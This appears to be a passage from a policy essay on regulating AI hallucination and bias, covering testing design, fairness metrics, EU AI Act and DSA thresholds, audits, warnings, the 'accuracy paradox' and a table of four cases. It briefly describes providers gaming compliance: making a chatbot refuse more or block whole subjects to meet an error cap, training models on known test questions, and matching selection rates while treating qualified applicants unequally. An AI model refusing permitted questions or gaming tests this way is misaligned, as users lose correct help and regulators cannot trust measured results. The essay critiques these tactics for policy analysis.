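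Regulators can act for people who don't know they have a claim, but they choose which cases to pursue. In 2025 the US government gave disparate impact a low priority, which left applicants like Mobley more dependent on private lawsuits. Regulators also need to find the problem. The Texas attorney general could start from a published hallucination rate, but a vendor has no reason to advertise that its hiring tool ranks older people low. Unless a law requires somebody to test the tool, the bias may again go unnoticed until an applicant has been rejected a hundred times.

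## Designing a legal test for the two failures

A regulator can look for harm before anyone complains, but only if the law specifies what to look for. Lawmakers who want to cover hallucination and bias must choose what to classify, what to measure, where to set the threshold, who measures it and what counts as compliance. For each choice, the obvious option would let a company comply without reducing harm.

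### Model, system or deployment

If regulators classify the model, one test covers every product that uses it. But results also depend on the people using the product. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews an experiment in which members of the public used leading language models to identify medical conditions and decide what to do about them. The participants did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who relied on their usual resources. A regulator who had tested only the models would have expected far better results.

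Testing the finished system would reveal problems that come from a vendor's instructions or software. But if fifty vendors use the same flawed model, each has to find the flaw separately, and none can retrain the model.

Testing each deployment separately is closest to the harm but often provides too little data. Suppose an employer assesses 250 men and 250 women a year and shortlists about 30% of them. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than four percentage points about a third of the time, so the employer could not detect a real gap of two points. If a regulator combined the records of 200 such employers, chance would rarely produce a gap above 0.6 points, and a real two-point gap would be obvious. But combining records can hide disparities that differ between jobs, as it did at pymetrics, so the regulator would have to compare similar jobs.

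### What to measure

The simplest rule on hallucination is a cap on wrong answers. Suppose the cap is 5% of all questions, and a chatbot answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly, gets 12 wrong and declines 8. Its provider could comply by making it decline more often, so that it gives 60 correct answers and 4 wrong ones, but users would lose 20 correct answers to avoid 8 wrong ones. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 2.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good. A provider could also block whole subjects. A chatbot that refuses every question about elections never gives a wrong voting date, but some voters will then ask a worse source.

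Lawmakers could add a minimum share of correct answers, but developers who know the test questions can train a model on them. A model that answers 80% of new questions correctly and has memorised the answers to half the test would score 90%, which halves its measured error rate. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) notes that such contamination rewards memorisation, and cites research in which models gave worse answers to questions with poor grammar. A test written in grammatical prose could therefore overstate how well a chatbot serves people writing in their second language. Secret questions would help, but the regulator would have to replace them regularly, because a provider can see them once the test runs on its servers.

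A tool can also satisfy a single measure of fairness and still be unfair. Suppose a law requires a hiring tool to shortlist older and younger applicants at the same rate, and 50 of the 100 applicants in each group are qualified. The tool might shortlist 40 qualified younger people and then pick 40 older people at random. The rates match, but a qualified younger applicant has an 80% chance of making the list and a qualified older one only 40%. About 20 of the older people shortlisted will be unqualified and do badly at interview, which could strengthen the prejudice the law was meant to reduce. Comparing selection rates among qualified applicants would expose the problem, although the two measures will often conflict if one group has more qualified applicants.

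### Where to set the threshold

Under the AI Act's capability test, a model can lose its systemic-risk classification even though its users and faults haven't changed. The DSA's user threshold misses services that dominate a small country or a single public function.

A better measure might be the share of the affected group that a system reaches, such as a country's voters or the applicants for one kind of job. This is close to what Hacker and colleagues mean by scale. Companies would argue about how to define the group, as they argue about how to define markets in competition law. For example, a tool might assess 3% of all job applicants but 70% of applicants for warehouse jobs.

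Limits on error rates are also hard to verify when the errors are rare. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a chatbot falsely accuses people of crimes less than once in ten million answers, a tester would need to check about 30 million answers and find no false accusations. A regulator can therefore set limits before release for common errors, but will depend heavily on reports from users for rare and serious ones.

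### Who measures

Providers know their models best but also have the strongest interest in a good result. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible safeguards. Depending on the area of risk, 62% to 87% agreed that independent audits before release would be effective, and 70% to 91% said the same of sharing reports of incidents and security threats. Harmful bias was one of the four areas, but hallucination was not. The results assume that the law requires these measures and that competent regulators oversee them, so they are weak evidence about an auditor who depends on the company for its next contract.

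Measuring bias can require sensitive data. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act let more companies use such data, but only where strictly necessary and after they have considered synthetic or less sensitive data. Orrick notes that the amendments don't require anyone to look for bias, although providers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to do so. Other companies may find it safer not to know whether their systems are biased. Lawmakers could remove that incentive by requiring companies to test for bias and send the results to the regulator.

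### Warnings as compliance

A general warning is the cheapest way to comply. The courts in Georgia and Hangzhou both considered warnings when they found that a provider had been careful enough. But Blanchard and colleagues found that such warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they used its diagnostic advice.

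More specific help worked better. Citing sources tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because it makes checking easier. Describing where a system tends to fail helped people find errors in three kinds of task. But explanations sometimes made people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. A law could therefore require a provider to test its warnings with ordinary users and show that they help users catch errors.

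A Canadian tribunal was stricter in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. The tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. This is a sensible rule for a company's statements about its own policies, because the company can check them against its own records. It would be much harder to apply to a chatbot that answers questions on any subject.

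### The accuracy paradox

Even a test that nobody could cheat might put too much weight on accuracy. Li and colleagues describe an "accuracy paradox" in which efforts to make models more accurate can leave other harms untouched, worsen them or create new ones. They want models to be accurate but think regulators treat accuracy as if it were enough.

Part of their argument is that users check a model's answers less as it improves, because they assume from its general record that the next answer is right. Suppose 10% of an old model's answers are false, and users check 80% of answers and catch every error in those they check. Two false answers in 100 get through. If a new model cuts false answers to 4% but users check only 40%, the number rises to 2.4. The time users save by checking less may still be worth more to them than avoiding the extra errors. Once fewer than 2% of answers are false,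 fewer errors get through than with the old model, even if users check nothing.

Li and colleagues also worry about harms that a count of false statements would miss. A chatbot might recommend a sponsored product and describe it correctly, flatter a user's opinions, or present a mainstream view as the only one. They fear that rules centred on accuracy would push providers towards safe, conventional answers and gradually narrow public debate.

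The paradox applies to bias too, because equality law sometimes requires people to ignore accurate information. A model might correctly predict that young women are more likely than other applicants to take parental leave. An employer who rejected them for that reason would still be discriminating, and a more accurate prediction would let the employer discriminate more precisely.

The evidence for the paradox is uneven. Li and colleagues make a conceptual argument and rely on other people's experiments. In one, 293 authors wrote stories with or without AI, and those written with AI were more fluent but more alike. This is good evidence of a harm that accuracy tests would miss. But the experiment compared writing with AI to writing without it, so it doesn't show that a more accurate model would make stories more alike.

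Some evidence supports the claim about trust. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites a finding that people's trust in a system depends on how accurate they believe it is. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people with access to AI checked facts less and did worse when answering medical questions.

Other research suggests that people don't simply check less as they trust more. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users about their experience of hallucinations and found that they had adjusted their trust to the task rather than losing it in general. They often limited their use of chatbots for academic or professional work. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) points out that chatbot users can quickly compare an answer with other sources, which was often impossible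 with the older decision tools that shaped theories of trust.

Blanchard and colleagues explain that the question is still open because nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer, and few measured whether people doubted or checked it. Researchers have not yet shown that an organisation's chatbot makes people less careful than an ordinary web search does. The paradox is therefore a weak reason to relax limits on false answers, though it is a good reason to test how people use a product.

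### Redefining systemic risk

Hacker and colleagues propose that the AI Act define systemic risk separately from which providers it regulates. A serious risk that could spread widely would count as systemic even if it came from a small or old model. The Act would then use separate criteria, such as computing power, benchmark results, release date or company size, to determine which providers must manage such risks.

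The change would mainly affect leading providers, which could no longer leave a bias off their lists on the grounds that their previous models had it too. It would do little about small or old models unless lawmakers also extended the duties to them. One argument for keeping the present condition is that if an older model does the same harm as a new one, regulating only the new one may just drive customers to the older one. That concern is reasonable, but employers have other reasons to prefer newer models, so many would probably still benefit from a less biased one.

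Hacker and colleagues would also drop the requirement of a significant impact on the EU market. Until that happens, they suggest that guidelines or a new recital explain that effects on fundamental rights count as effects on the market. A regulator would then not have to express the harm from a wrong voting date as economic losses.

Removing the condition would require careful drafting, because the word "significant" in the definition applies to the market impact. If legislators deleted the whole phrase, even a trivial negative effect on health or rights might qualify, as long as it was specific to advanced models and could spread. They could avoid this by requiring the negative effects themselves to be significant.

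### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues propose a legal duty to minimise careless speech. It would apply to providers of general chatbots and specialised tools, and to commercial products based on them. Because they do not want any government or company to be the sole judge of truth, they would require providers to use diverse and representative sources, report on how they align their models with the truth, and involve the public, especially on contested subjects.

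Wachter and colleagues' most promising precedent is a German case about Google's autocomplete function, which suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when users typed in a businessman's name. The Federal Court of Justice found that this infringed his rights, although the suggestions came from other people's searches. But Google had to act only after it learned of the problem, and then had to prevent similar infringements. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that careless speech rarely damages anyone's reputation so directly. The case therefore supports a duty to correct reported errors better than it supports a duty to be truthful from the start.

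A general duty would be hard to enforce. A provider could publish long reports about its sources while its chatbot kept inventing references. Diverse sources help with a question about minimum wages but not with one about a voting date, which has a single right answer. A regulator that can fine a company for careless speech must decide which speech was careless. The US order on "woke AI" shows how a demand for truthfulness can come with a political view of what is true.

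A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. It could require providers to test answers to questions that have an official answer, such as questions about voting rules, and to correct reported errors by a deadline. A wholly new law is also less necessary than it was in 2024, when Wachter and colleagues thought the DSA would probably not apply to services like ChatGPT.

### Counting patterns in complaints

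*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) points out that one person's bad experience does not necessarily indicate a problem with the whole system. The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents is better suited to a single disaster than to a hiring tool that ranks older people slightly low. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose collecting reports in a database and searching them for patterns, much as health authorities do with reports of vaccine side effects.

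Anyone who thought a system had treated them badly could file a report in a database. The database's operator would compare each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone the system had assessed. If older people make up 20% of applicants but file 35% of reports, their share of reports is 1.75 times their share of applicants. Older people may be more likely to report the same harm, but if they report it at most 1.25 times as often as the average applicant, their risk of harm is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, times the average. The operator could repeat the test as reports arrive, correcting for the number of checks and groups.

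Dai and colleagues tried this approach on real data about vaccine side effects and mortgage decisions. It identified groups already known to suffer more harm, with only a fraction of the data used in the original discoveries.

The method depends heavily on assumptions about who reports. If older applicants suffer twice the average harm but are half as likely to report it, their share of reports will look normal. Rejected applicants often can't tell whether a decision was wrong, and campaigners could flood the database with false reports. The operator also needs to know the make-up of the whole applicant pool, which usually only the employer or vendor knows. The results would therefore be more useful for choosing which systems to audit than for deciding whom to fine.

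A similar comparison could work for hallucinations, using topics instead of groups of people. If voting in one region accounted for 1% of the questions users asked a chatbot but 10% of its error reports, a regulator would know to examine the chatbot's answers on that topic.

### Leaving both failures to rules on use

The least ambitious option is to stop treating either failure as a systemic risk and rely on the rules for high-risk uses. These rules suit biased decisions best, but Hacker and colleagues argue that providers of high-risk systems must also manage hallucination under their general duty to manage risks.

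However, Li and colleagues object that the Act requires accuracy where oversight already exists but not elsewhere, such as when people ask about their health. They mistakenly include evaluating CVs among the unregulated uses, but they are right about health advice. General chatbots would still need rules based on reach.

Rules on how AI is used also do little about a flaw in a model that vendors share, unless lawmakers require the model's developer to investigate when several vendors report the same fault.

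### Four cases

The table applies the AI Act, the DSA, Hacker and colleagues' criteria and individual liability to four cases. In the benefits case, which is hypothetical, every benefits office in one country uses a tool that runs on a small language model from 2023. The tool assesses claims and recommends whether to pay them. It wrongly recommends refusing 2% of eligible claimants, or 10,000 of 500,000 a year, and officials usually follow its recommendations.

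| Case | AI Act | DSA | Hacker and colleagues' criteria | Individual liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot falsely accuses one person | Probably no duty specific to the error: general chat is not a high-risk use, and one reply is not a systemic risk | Indirect: a very large service must assess risks to people's rights, but the victim gets no compensation from this | Not systemic if such cases are exceptional | Best fit: data protection law requires accuracy; defamation depends partly on who read the accusation |
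| Many employers share a biased CV model | High-risk from December 2027; systemic-risk duties doubtful if older models are equally biased | No: the tool is neither a platform nor a search engine | Probably systemic if it excludes much of a group, since later corrections can't restore lost years of work | Possible under discrimination law, but applicants lack the data to prove bias |
| A search assistant gives millions a wrong voting date | Not high-risk, because the provider did not intend to influence votes; systemic risk uncertain, because weaker models make such errors too | Best fit for a very large service, which must assess risks to elections | Systemic: the error reaches many voters, damages the election as a whole and is hard to undo | Weak: most voters have no financial loss to claim |
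| Benefits offices share a small, older model | High-risk because of its use, but existing tools may have until August 2030; too weak a model for systemic-risk duties | No: the tool is neither a platform nor a search engine | Strong on scale and lasting harm, weaker on collective harm and complexity | Claimants can appeal, but each appeal usually corrects one decision |

In the voting case, the DSA covers the right risk, but enforcement may come too late. An annual assessment could lead the provider to test election answers in advance. If an error still appears a week before the vote, a fine the following year won't help the voters it misled. The provider would need a way for election officials to report the error and a way to correct it within hours.

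The benefits case is the clearest example of harm that does not depend on advanced capabilities. It may also be worse than the hiring case, because a rejected job applicant can try an employer with different software, while a benefits claimant has nowhere else to apply. Public authorities will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. But if the exemption for existing tools applies, the benefits tool would not have to meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030. By then, at the assumed rate, it would have wrongly recommended refusal for more than 35,000 people.

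Hacker and colleagues leave open whether a risk must meet all four of their criteria to be systemic, and the classification of the benefits case depends on the answer. The tool reaches every claimant in the country, and a family that loses its home may never fully recover. But if each mistake harms only one household and does not spread to other decisions, there is little collective harm or complexity. A test that required all four criteria would exclude the case, while one that required only large scale and irreversible harm would include it. The less demanding test seems better here, because a predictable error can do as much damage as an unpredictable one to the people who lose their income.
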